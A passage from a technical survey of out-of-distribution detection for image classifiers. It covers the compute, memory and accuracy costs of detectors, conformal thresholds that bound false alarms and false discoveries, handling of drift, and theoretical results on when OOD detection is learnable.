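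ISH needs ten epochs on top of a finished model, or about thirty times as much. AugMix doubles the training time and takes extra GPU memory, according to Xu and colleagues. LogitNorm only changes the loss, so it adds almost no computation for a team that is about to train a new classifier anyway. A team with a finished model has to fine-tune it.

Some methods need much more computing resources. Zhang and colleagues could not run CSI, VOS or NPOS on ImageNet with two 24 GB GPUs, though a company would probably have the hardware to do so. VOS has to sample outliers for every class throughout training, and NPOS has to search for nearest neighbors, so both need more computation as the dataset grows.

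### Time per input

Zhang and colleagues also timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 and one 24 GB GPU. They averaged five runs and left out data loading. Softmax, the largest logit and ReAct added little to the network's normal running time. ASH, *k*-NN, rotation prediction and CIDER were among the slow methods, some of which took orders of magnitude longer.

Training-time methods can still be slower than the baseline at test time. Rotation prediction runs the network on rotated copies of each image, and CIDER searches the training features because its score is a *k*-NN distance. LogitNorm and outlier exposure use the softmax score, so they are as fast as the baseline.

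Counting multiplications helps to separate unavoidable costs from slow code. ResNet-50 itself needs about 4 billion per image. These are rough figures for what a detector adds, with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and the full ImageNet training set:

| Detector | Extra multiplications per image |
|---|---|
| CORE | 4,000 |
| ASH or SCALE | 2 million |
| Mahalanobis, sharing work between classes | 6 million |
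| *k*-NN, comparing with every stored vector | 2.6 billion |
| Mahalanobis, treating each class separately | 4.2 billion |

The detector in *CORE* (2026) requires the least computation of any in the table, only two dot products. It combines the classifier's confidence with a check on the part of the feature vector that doesn't affect the predicted class's score.

ASH finds a percentile of 2,048 numbers and runs the last layer again, which takes about 0.05% of the network's computation. This can't explain a large slowdown. Park and colleagues combined FOLD with ASH and measured about the same time as a standard forward pass, using batches of 256 on an A100 GPU. The slow ASH timing is therefore probably due to the code or the setup rather than the method.

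Mahalanobis distance also depends heavily on the code. Multiplying out the formula gives

*D*ₖ(*x*) = *h*ᵀΣ⁻¹*h* − 2*h*ᵀΣ⁻¹*μ*ₖ + *μ*ₖᵀΣ⁻¹*μ*ₖ

The term *h*ᵀΣ⁻¹*h* is the same for every class, so the detector needs to compute it only once per image, which takes about 4.2 million multiplications. The builder can compute Σ⁻¹*μ*ₖ and the final term in advance, leaving one dot product per class, or 2 million multiplications across the 1,000 classes. Code that evaluates the original formula separately for each class does as much arithmetic as the network. This may be why Park and colleagues found relative Mahalanobis distance slow on each input as well as in setup.

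An exhaustive *k*-NN search adds about 65% to the network's arithmetic and requires the GPU to read the whole collection of stored features. The collection is about 10 GB, so reading it takes about 10 milliseconds at a terabyte per second. A batch of 200 images can share one read, but an image processed alone needs its own, so a team that processes one image at a time should measure speed that way. An approximate search is faster because it compares the input with only part of the collection, but it sometimes misses a close neighbor.

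The choice of detector may hardly affect speed on small problems. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* timed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on a DenseNet and found its method about as fast as plain Mahalanobis distance, because extracting the features took most of the time. But the method's own computation grows with the cube of the number of features, so it would be 64 times as large for a network with four times as many features.

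Better code cannot remove the extra computation from running the network more than once. AdaSCALE runs it again on an altered image, and TriScore runs it three times.

### Memory

ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images. If a *k*-NN detector stores 2,048 features for each, at 4 bytes per feature, it needs

1,281,167 × 2,048 × 4 ≈ 10.5 billion bytes

or 10.5 GB. ResNet-50's weights take up about 0.1 GB, so the detector is a hundred times the size of the classifier it protects.

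A team can shrink the collection in several ways. Storing each feature in 2 bytes halves it to 5.2 GB. Compressing each vector to 128 numbers, the length CIDER uses on its sphere, would reduce it to 0.66 GB. Keeping a random 1% of the images reduces it to 105 MB and cuts the search computation by a factor of 100, but leaves only about 13 images per class. The team then has to choose a new *k*, because the tenth-nearest neighbor in a 1% sample is about as far away as the thousandth in the full set. Any of these steps can affect detection, so the team should repeat its test afterward.

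Mahalanobis distance needs feature vectors only during fitting. Afterward the detector stores a covariance matrix (17 MB) and 1,000 class averages (8 MB), and the relative version adds about 17 MB. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless group Mahalanobis distance with *k*-NN as a method that needs a lot of space for feature vectors.

A detector can also work without any training data. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced DART, which learns from the inputs it receives in use. It splits the first batch into likely ID and likely OOD images by their softmax scores and averages the features of each group. It then scores later images by their relative distance to the two averages, which it keeps updating. For ResNet-50's final features, the two averages take up 16 KB, and DART keeps another pair for each earlier layer it uses.

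In exchange, DART relies on the mix of ID and OOD inputs. In the main tests by Lee and colleagues, half of every batch was OOD. If most batches contain no OOD images, DART will still split each batch in two, and its OOD average may drift toward unusual ID images.

### Classification accuracy

Xu and colleagues measured that ReAct and ASH lower ImageNet accuracy from 76.18% to 75.58% and 75.51%, respectively, if the system takes its labels from the reshaped features. Their own method, SCALE, left accuracy at 76.18%. Taking the labels from the original features avoids the loss. This requires running the last layer twice, which adds almost no computation.

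A training-time method changes the classifier itself, so no such repair is available. These are some of the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.06% | 77.25% | 86.37% | 76.18% |
| VOS | 94.31% | 77.20% | 86.23% | not tested |
| Outlier exposure | 94.63% | 76.84% | 85.82% | not tested |
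| Rotation prediction | 95.35% | 76.03% | 86.37% | 76.55% |
| G-ODIN | 94.70% | 74.46% | 84.56% | 74.85% |
| MOS | 94.83% | 76.98% | 85.60% | 72.81% |
| UDG | 92.36% | 71.54% | 68.11% | not tested |
| CSI | 91.16% | 61.60% | not tested | not tested |

Most training methods are reported to lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. That is fair for three of the benchmarks, but on CIFAR-100 seven of the twelve methods with a reported accuracy lost more than a point. In the worst cases, CSI raised the error rate on CIFAR-100 from 23% to 38%, and UDG more than doubled the error rate on ImageNet-200. CIDER and NPOS have no accuracy figures because neither trains a final classification layer.

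Some training methods improve accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, AugMix raised it to 77.63% and LogitNorm to 76.45%. ISH reached 76.74%, but Xu and colleagues got 76.84% from ten more epochs of ordinary training, so ISH's gain came from the extra epochs.

Even a small loss can outweigh better detection when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives a million images a day and one in a thousand is OOD. A new training method that catches another 20% of the OOD images would stop 200 mistakes a day. If it also lowers accuracy by half a point, it adds about 5,000 wrong labels. The exchange may still be worthwhile if a missed OOD input does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, but AUROC alone would not reveal that there was an exchange to consider. (Outlier exposure can cost much more accuracy than this under covariate shift.)

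### Outliers for tuning

Outlier exposure needs a large outlier set for training. Choosing the settings of a post-hoc detector often requires outliers too, though far fewer. Krumpl and colleagues tuned eight of their 21 detectors, including SCALE, ReAct and *k*-NN. They did not tune the other 13, which include softmax, energy, Gram and relative Mahalanobis distance.

The choice of tuning outliers can change the result. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned the same detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD, and performance varied enough to change the detectors' ranking. Artificial outliers have the same problem. Tuning *k*-NN for a ResNet-50 on images of random noise gave a near-OOD AUROC of 60.1% on ImageNet-1K, while tuning it on ID images altered to mislead the classifier gave 71.2%. Because *k* is this detector's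 only setting, a poor choice of *k* accounts for the whole eleven-point difference.

One proposal is to tune the detector using the training classes. The builder trains extra copies of the classifier, each with some classes left out, and treats images from the missing classes as OOD. The detector for the original classifier then uses the settings that work best on average across these copies.

With these settings, ReAct, ASH and *k*-NN scored within about a point of their ImageNet-1K results with settings tuned on OpenOOD's real outliers. Detectors with more settings lost more on far-OOD images. VRA, which reshapes activations and has three settings, fell from 94.9% to 91.9%, and PLF, a similar method with seven, fell from 95.3% to 91.9%. Part of the gap may arise because OpenOOD's tuning images come from the same source as one of its far-OOD test sets.

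This approach needs no outliers but requires extra training. Mondal and colleagues tried six numbers of left-out classes on ImageNet-1K, with five random selections of each, so they needed 30 extra networks. They report about half an hour per experiment on a workstation. Finishing a standard 90-epoch ImageNet run in that time would require processing 64,000 images a second, so the figure probably refers to smaller datasets or shorter training. A builder could avoid most of the work by trying only one number of left-out classes. On ImageNet-200, the choice of number changed each detector's average AUROC by less than a point.

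Park and colleagues make imitation outliers from ID images, which requires no extra training. Using these outliers to choose FOLD's setting lowered its average AUROC over four benchmarks from 87.2% to 86.2%. The loss was larger for FOLD combined with ReAct, with AUROC on ImageNet-1K falling from 88.0% to 83.9%.

For most teams, a few hundred real outliers will be a better choice than either alternative.

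### Stored features and new versions

A *k*-NN detector stores representations of its training images. Zhang and colleagues warn that methods such as *k*-NN and SHE are vulnerable to privacy attacks because they rely on such representations.

With *k* = 1, a training image is at distance zero from its own stored features, so anyone who has the image and can see the detector's raw scores can check whether it was used in training. If the classifier was trained on scans from a cancer clinic, a match reveals that the person scanned was a patient there. Using a larger *k* or returning only "accept" or "flag" makes the check harder, but neither helps if someone copies the stored vectors. SHE and Mahalanobis distance use class averages, which mix many images and probably reveal less about any one of them.

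Stored features can also go out of date whenever the network's weights change, so the team has to collect the vectors again or refit the averages and covariance. This takes one pass through the training set, if the team still has it. Softmax and energy need no refitting, but like any other detector they need to be tested again.

A team using a training-time method has to repeat the special training for each new version of the classifier. It also has to test the classifier again, because overall accuracy can rise even when the classifier makes new mistakes on particular classes.

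### A budget for a deployed ImageNet model

For example, a team might use an ordinary ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, to classify a million images a day on a GPU that can classify 3,000 images a second or train on 1,000. The team takes the predicted labels from the unmodified features, so post-hoc detectors don't affect classification accuracy.

| Option | GPU time to prepare | Extra computation per image | Extra memory | Accuracy | Settings to tune |
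|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | none | under 0.1% | almost none | 76.18% | 1 |
| AdaSCALE | almost none | 100% to 200% | almost none | 76.18% | 2 |
| *k*-NN, all images | 7 minutes | about 65% | 10.5 GB | 76.18% | 1 |
| ISH with SCALE | 3.6 hours | under 0.1% | almost none | 76.74% | 1 |
| AugMix with SCALE | at least 64 hours | under 0.1% | almost none | 77.64% | 1 |

The preparation times leave out tuning. Tuning with a few hundred outliers takes minutes of GPU time, plus the time needed to collect the images. Tuning by leaving out classes means training 30 networks for a detector described as needing no training. At 90 epochs per network, this would take about 33 days on this GPU, more than 200 times as long as ISH.

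SCALE is the obvious method to try first because it takes almost no extra computation. If it misses too many near-OOD images, AdaSCALE and ISH with SCALE both improve on it by similar amounts. ISH requires ten epochs of training once, which is as much computation as classifying 38 million images. AdaSCALE requires at least one more run of the network for every image, and probably a backward pass as well to find the pixels that matter least. At a million images a day, AdaSCALE's added computation exceeds that of ISH after roughly three to five weeks. A team that replaces its classifier every month would therefore use about the same amount of computation with either method, while one that keeps the same classifier for a year would use far less with ISH.

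## Setting the threshold and bounding false alarms

Whichever detector a team chooses, it still has to decide how low a score must be before the system flags an input. It can set this threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate, and the proof assumes nothing about the network or the score. The method therefore works for post-hoc and training-time detectors alike. It needs a few hundred to a few thousand ID inputs and one run of the network on each. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the procedure:

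1. Set aside *n* ID inputs that played no part in training the model, fitting the detector or choosing its settings. This is the *calibration set*. The inputs need no class labels, but they must be ID.
2. Compute the detector's score for each of them.
3. For a new input *x*, compute the *conformal p-value*:

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below *S*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

4. Flag the input if *p*(*x*) ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms.

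Suppose there are *n* = 1,000 calibration images and α is 5%. If 12 of them score at or below an image of a teapot, the teapot's p-value is 13/1,001, or 1.3%, and the detector flags it. If 240 score at or below an image of a dog behind a fence, the dog's p-value is 24.1%, and the detector accepts it. The detector only has to store the 50th-lowest calibration score, because it flags exactly those inputs that score below it.

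With *n* calibration images, the p-value is at least 1/(*n* + 1), so a team that has 1,000 images and sets α below about 0.1% will never flag anything.

### Why the bound holds for any score

The proof requires the new ID input and the calibration inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If all 1,001 scores are sorted and there are no ties, the new input is equally likely to be in any of the 1,001 places, so the chance that it is among the lowest 50 is 50/1,001, just under 5%. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes a false alarm less likely.

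This argument uses only the order of the scores, so the bound would also hold for a detector that gave every image a random score. That detector would flag 5% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs, so the bound does not limit how many OOD inputs a detector misses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the same warning about a failure detector for robots, whose calibration limits false alarms but does not guarantee that it will detect a failure.

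Reusing the training set for calibration breaks the assumption, because the network and the detector have already adapted to those inputs. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. With a 10% target, thresholds set on training data gave an average false-alarm rate of 19.4%, compared with 10.0% for thresholds set on held-out ID data. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift between the training and test data, but overfitting could also produce it. A team should also avoid calibrating on the images it used to choose between detectors.

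The 5% is an average over all ID inputs, so the rate for a small group can be much higher. If one ID image in ten is a horse, the detector could flag half of the horses and no other images and still meet the target. Using a separate calibration set for each *predicted* class bounds the rate within each of those classes, for example among inputs that the classifier labels "horse". But each class then needs enough calibration images, which is difficult with ImageNet's thousand classes.

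### The calibration set in hand

The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a team has just one. If its 1,000 images happen to include unusually few odd ones, the threshold will be too high and the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as the team keeps that threshold.

If the scores have no ties and the inputs are independent, the actual false-alarm rate across calibration sets follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and *n* + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. For *n* = 1,000 and α = 5%, this is Beta(50, 951), which has a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and about 8% give a rate above 6%.

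In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this on more than 530,000 images of house numbers. They made 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, set a 10% threshold on each and measured the false-alarm rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted distribution.

A team can allow for bad luck by using a stricter cutoff. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, give a simple recipe. The team picks a target α and an acceptable chance of failure δ, then finds the largest ℓ for which a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) variable is at most α with probability 1 − δ. The detector flags an input if its p-value is at most ℓ/(*n* + 1). For a target of 5% and a 10% chance of failure, the recipe gives these cutoffs:

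| Calibration images | Standard deviation of the rate at the ordinary 5% cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.7% |

With 1,000 calibration images, the stricter cutoff keeps the actual false-alarm rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. The detector then flags only 4.1% of ID inputs on average, but it also misses more OOD inputs. This increase in misses is much larger with 100 images, so collecting another 900 is probably worth the effort.

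This recipe works for a single target false-alarm rate, α, fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the bound holds for every α at once, which lets a team choose α after seeing the results. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% chance that the bound fails, one version of their adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%.

The same adjustment gives a cautious estimate of a detector's AUROC without changing the detector. When Novello and colleagues applied it to OpenOOD results with a 1% chance of failure, most AUROCs fell by one or two percentage points. For *k*-NN on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. Corrections of this size are a reason not to give much weight to half-point leads.

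### Several detectors at once

Flagging an input whenever any of several detectors flags it would catch more OOD inputs, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate. Eleven independent detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would together flag 43% of ID inputs.

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, correct for this without assuming that the detectors are independent. For *K* scores, their method computes a p-value from each, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and flags the input if for any *i* the *i*-th smallest is at most

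*i*α / (*K* · *C*), where *C* = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)

The constant ε is a safety margin for chance variation in the calibration set, and a smaller ε requires more calibration images. With five scores, α = 10% and ε = 1, flagging an image requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.44%, or the second smallest at most 0.88%, and so on up to 2.2% for the largest.

The tests combined eleven scores from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis and Gram scores from five layers each, and the energy score. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combination caught 97.0% to 98.0% of the images in each of four OOD sets. Energy alone caught 73% to 81%, and Gram, the best single method, caught 92% to 96%. The four sets did not include CIFAR-100, a standard near-OOD test for CIFAR-10, so the gain there is unknown.

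### How many of the flags are right

As an earlier example showed, most flags can be wrong when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose an ImageNet classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are near-OOD. Xu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 59.76% for SCALE on near-OOD images. Assuming that this counts misses, as their definition implies, the result is:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ID images | 495 | 9,405 |
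| 100 OOD images | 40 | 60 |

Only 40 of the 535 flags are correct, or about 7%. Retraining with ISH lowers the FPR95 to 55.73%, so four more OOD images are caught, but the share of correct flags rises by less than a percentage point. Even if a detector caught all 100 OOD images at this threshold, only 17% of its flags would be correct. If 10% of the images were OOD instead of 1%, SCALE's flags would be correct 47% of the time.

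The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags that are wrong. Someone who has to review every flag may care more about this rate than about the false-alarm rate. To keep it below α, a team can collect a batch of *m* inputs and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts their p-values and finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th smallest is at most *r*α/*m*. It then flags the *r* inputs with the smallest p-values.

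For example, take ten inputs and α = 10%. The limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.2% and 3%, and the rest are above 20%, the procedure flags those four inputs.

Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few low scores, every new input gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence. However, Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, can raise too many false alarms. With large samples and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

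Controlling false discoveries takes many more calibration images than controlling false alarms. For a batch of 10,000 and α = 10%, the limit for the *r*-th smallest p-value is *r*/100,000. With 1,000 calibration images, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, so the procedure cannot flag anything unless at least 100 inputs score below every calibration image. About ten ID inputs would do so by chance, so roughly 90 of the 100 OOD images would have to as well. With SCALE, only 40 of them score below even the much looser 5% threshold, so the procedure would usually flag nothing, which satisfies the limit on false discoveries but makes the detector useless. With 100,000 calibration images, it could flag a single very clear outlier.

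This guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues can make it hold for a chosen share of those sets by using the adjusted p-values, but this detects fewer outliers, and the size of the drop varies widely. In their tests on tabular data with 10% outliers and a false discovery target of 20%, the adjustment reduced the share of outliers detected from 68% to 61% for credit card fraud and from 42% to 10% for handwritten digits.

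Even then, the share of wrong flags in one particular batch can be well above its expected value. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) bounds the share in the batch itself. The p-values of ID inputs depend only on ranks, so they can be simulated with random numbers in place of scores. Many simulations give a curve that serves as an upper limit on the share of ID inputs with p-values below each threshold. Multiplying the curve by the batch size gives a limit on the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the total number of flags gives a limit on their share. With, say, 90% probability, the limit holds at all thresholds simultaneously, so a reviewer can see how many flags each threshold would produce before choosing one.

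### Outliers in the calibration set

Large calibration sets are hard to check by hand, and some of their images may be OOD. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that this usually makes the detector flag too few inputs. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 calibration images are OOD and have the 20 lowest scores. The threshold is still the 50th-lowest score overall, but that is only the 30th-lowest among the 980 ID images, so the false-alarm rate falls to about 3% and the detector misses more OOD inputs. The bound on false alarms can fail if the OOD calibration images tend to score higher than the ID ones, as they might with a poor detector or with images designed to fool it.

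### When familiar inputs drift

If the ID inputs change after calibration, they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, and the bound no longer applies. This may be a serious problem, since drawings and corrupted photographs of known objects often scored as low as unknown objects in the full-spectrum tests described earlier.

When the team knows how the inputs have changed, it can reweight the calibration set. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the formula, which it credits to Jin and Candès. Each input gets a weight *w*, equal to its probability density after the change divided by its density before, and the p-value becomes

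*p*(*x*) = (*w*(*x*) + total weight of calibration inputs with scores at or below *S*(*x*)) / (*w*(*x*) + total weight of all calibration inputs)

If horses go from 10% of the ID inputs to 20%, each horse in the calibration set counts double and each cat or dog counts 8/9. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) uses similar weights to restore control of false discoveries. But weighting only changes the proportions of what the calibration set already contains, so it can't show how drawings score if the set has none.

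The team usually has to estimate the weights, which weakens the guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) estimates them by training a simple model to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Its software also gives every new input a weight of 1 instead of the estimated weight, so the original theorem does not strictly apply.

A team can at least monitor for drift. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a *conformal martingale*, which works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the p-values will not be evenly spread between 0 and 1. Each p-value compares the latest input with all the earlier ones. Without drift, the p-values are independent and evenly spread, so the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. A large fortune is good evidence that something has changed. The change could be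 a new camera or a rise in the number of OOD inputs, which call for opposite responses.

Some detectors adapt to change by updating their stored examples from the unlabeled inputs they receive, but this can make detection worse. Balachandran tested a detector that added the most suspicious inputs to a collection of OOD examples. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the collection ended up ID, and AUROC fell by an average of 16 percentage points. ID inputs in the collection made similar ID inputs look suspicious, so the detector added those too.

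Balachandran's alternative, CDC, sets the threshold directly on the unlabeled inputs. Suppose at most 5% of them are OOD and the target for false alarms is 10%. The detector flags the lowest-scoring 9.5% of all inputs. Even if every flag is wrong, it has flagged at most 9.5 of every 95 ID inputs, which is 10%. CDC estimates the upper limit on the OOD share from the p-values, and this estimate is reliable only under certain conditions on the drift. It also leaves a margin for sampling error. In 1,695 test cases with drift, CDC always met the 10% target, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.2%. It caught a median of 67% of the OOD inputs that an ideally placed threshold would have caught.

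No method without labels can do much better in the worst case. Suppose 5% of inputs are OOD and look exactly like the most unusual 10% of ID inputs. The two groups together make up 5% + 9.5% = 14.5% of all inputs. The same unlabeled inputs could have come from a system with no OOD inputs, whose ID inputs had become more unusual. In that system, the detector may flag at most 10% of all inputs. Because the unlabeled inputs are the same in both cases, this limit applies to both. The detector can therefore flag at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the unusual group, and so catches at most 69% of the OOD inputs.

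Labels remove this ambiguity. *ASAT* (2025) uses human labels to update the score and the threshold during deployment, but it limits the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts rather than the false alarm rate. It also assumes that the OOD inputs stay the same and leaves covariate shift to future work. For false alarms, a simpler option is to collect a new calibration set after the change and repeat the original procedure. Reviewers should draw the set at random from all recent inputs and remove any that are OOD. If they used only accepted inputs, the set would contain too few low scores and the new threshold would be too high.

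## Whether any guarantee covers missed inputs

A conformal threshold limits false alarms because a team can collect ID inputs in advance and score them with the detector. Misses depend on which OOD inputs turn up after deployment, and the team usually has no sample of those beforehand.

If the team can name and sample one kind of OOD input, ordinary statistics can bound the detector's miss rate on that kind. For example, if a detector flags all 300 photographs in a random sample of wolves, its miss rate for wolves is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a detector that missed 1% of wolves would flag all 300 only 4.9% of the time. This bound does not cover other kinds of input, such as donkeys. A guarantee for every kind of OOD input has to rest on assumptions about how the ID data relates to inputs nobody has seen.

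### A definition of "learnable"

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, set up the problem as follows:

1. A *domain* pairs a distribution of labeled ID inputs with a distribution of OOD inputs. The *domain space* is the set of all pairs that the detector might face.
2. The learner receives *n* labeled ID inputs and no OOD inputs. It picks a rule that gives every input either one of the known classes or the label "OOD".
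3. In use, a share α of the inputs is OOD. The *risk* of the rule is

*R* = (1 − α) · *R*(in) + α · *R*(out)

Here *R*(in) is the average loss on ID inputs, from false alarms and wrong class labels, and *R*(out) is the average loss on OOD inputs. If every mistake counts equally, *R*(out) is the miss rate.

4. Detection is *learnable* in the domain space if a single algorithm gets close to the lowest risk that any available rule could reach. The average gap must shrink to zero as *n* grows, and it must do so at the same rate for every domain in the space.

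This definition allows errors that no rule could avoid, but it requires the same algorithm to work for every domain and every α, since a team rarely knows α in advance. Ordinary classification meets a similar standard for all distributions if the set of available rules is not too complex.

From the definition, Fang and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for every domain and every α:

lowest *R* = (1 − α) · lowest *R*(in) + α · lowest *R*(out)

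On the right-hand side, the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk may come from different rules. The condition therefore requires a single rule that comes arbitrarily close to both.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose 20% of a pet classifier's ID photographs show huskies, and half of all wolf photographs look exactly like them. In one world every OOD input is a wolf, and in the other every OOD input is a teapot. Half of the inputs are OOD in both worlds, and the detector handles everything else perfectly, so the only decision is what to do with husky-like images. These are the shares of all inputs that it gets wrong:

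| Rule for husky-like images | OOD inputs are wolves | OOD inputs are teapots |
|---|---|---|
| Flag them | 10% | 10% |
| Accept them | 25% | 0% |

The best rule flags them in the first world and accepts them in the second. The ID photographs come from the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner can't use them to tell which world it is in. Whichever rule it picks, it does at least ten percentage points worse in one of the worlds than the best rule for that world, and more photographs of pets would not help.

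A learner that knew the OOD inputs were wolves would still need to know α. If only 10% of the inputs are wolves, flagging husky-like images gets 18% of all inputs wrong and accepting them gets 5% wrong, so the best rule is now to accept them.

The wolf world violates the condition above because no rule avoids both false alarms and misses, although accepting every input avoids the first and flagging every input avoids the second. Fang and colleagues prove that the condition fails in this way whenever ID and OOD inputs overlap and the available rules can bring each kind of error to zero separately. If the domain space includes every possible pair of distributions, some pairs overlap, and detection is not learnable.

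Using AUROC instead of risk removes α from the problem, since AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. But a single ranking of inputs still has to be the best one whether the OOD inputs are wolves or teapots, and Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUROC.

### When ID and OOD inputs never overlap

Detection isn't always learnable, even when ID and OOD inputs never coincide. Real images may meet that condition, since a photograph of a wolf may always differ in some detail from one of a husky. But suppose the ID inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 with one number missing, and every OOD input is the missing number. After 500 random draws from the ID inputs, the learner has seen about 393 different numbers. If it accepts the other 607, it misses every OOD input, and if it flags them, it raises a false alarm on 61% of ID inputs. More draws would eventually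 identify the missing number, but if the range could be any length, no number of draws chosen in advance would always be enough.

Fang and colleagues prove that, for neural networks that use softmax or energy scores, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping domains only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, but that is of little practical use. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10. Since any image outside the training set is OOD in some of the allowed domains, the learner would have to see almost every image that it should later accept.

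Detection is learnable in some narrower domain spaces. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions, it is learnable if and only if each of them has a single rule that is close to the best for the ID inputs and for every OOD distribution that might accompany it. It is also learnable if there is a fixed gap between ID and OOD inputs, which is how Fang and colleagues define far-OOD detection. In that case, for inputs within a bounded range, a *k*-NN detector approaches the lowest possible risk as the training set grows. They describe the theory of near-OOD detection as an open question and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

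### Guarantees without a fixed sample size

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the requirement that learning be uniform. In *uniform* learning, which Fang and colleagues study, a single limit on the amount of data needed for a given accuracy applies to every domain. In *non-uniform* learning, the algorithm may keep collecting ID inputs until it has enough. It must eventually stop, but nobody can say in advance when.

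Their general procedure accepts an input only if the input lies outside the OOD region of every domain in the space that could have produced the training data. If the true domain is in the space, the procedure never misses an OOD input. It may raise many false alarms at first, but these should become rarer as more data rules out more domains.

Suppose the builder knows that every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every possible ID input. A ball of radius τ around a training input then contains no OOD inputs, so the detector can accept any input inside one of these balls and flag the rest. Even with a single training example, it misses no OOD inputs, although it flags nearly everything. Each new example adds a ball and reduces false alarms, which the builder can measure on fresh ID inputs to decide when to stop. This is the reverse of conformal calibration, because an assumption about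 the OOD inputs rules out misses while the builder has to measure the false alarms.

The number of examples needed depends on how spread out the ID data is. If the ID inputs form *M* equally common clusters, each small enough for one ball to cover, reducing false alarms to 5% takes about 3*M* examples. That is 300 examples for 100 clusters and three million for a million. Someone who doesn't know *M* cannot choose a sufficient number beforehand.

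If the diameter of the ID region has a known limit, so does the number of balls needed, which makes uniform learning possible. But in the worst case this number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Splitting the range of each of ResNet-50's 2,048 features in half gives more than 10⁶¹⁶ cells.

Garov and Chaudhuri work through several sets of assumptions, for inputs with two or more dimensions:

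| What the builder assumes | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A gap of more than τ between them | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
| No overlap, and the ID or the OOD density changes gradually | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | Not in general | Not in general |
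| No overlap, a convex ID region, and an ID distribution with a density | Possible | Not in general |

The result in the first row is stronger than that of Fang and colleagues because it applies to any set of rules and even to non-uniform learning. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learner can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping domains, where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of accepting everything.

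The third row is the most relevant to near-OOD detection, since it doesn't require a gap. If the OOD density has to rise gradually from zero at the edge of the ID region, a small enough ball around a training input contains very few OOD inputs. But the builder needs to know how quickly the OOD density can change, and can't learn this from ID data alone.

A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the learner can accept everything inside the tightest convex shape around its training data. This fails if nearly all the ID inputs lie exactly on a circle, because the shape around any finite sample is a polygon that leaves almost the whole circle outside. The last row is more favorable because an ID distribution with a density cannot concentrate on such a thin edge.

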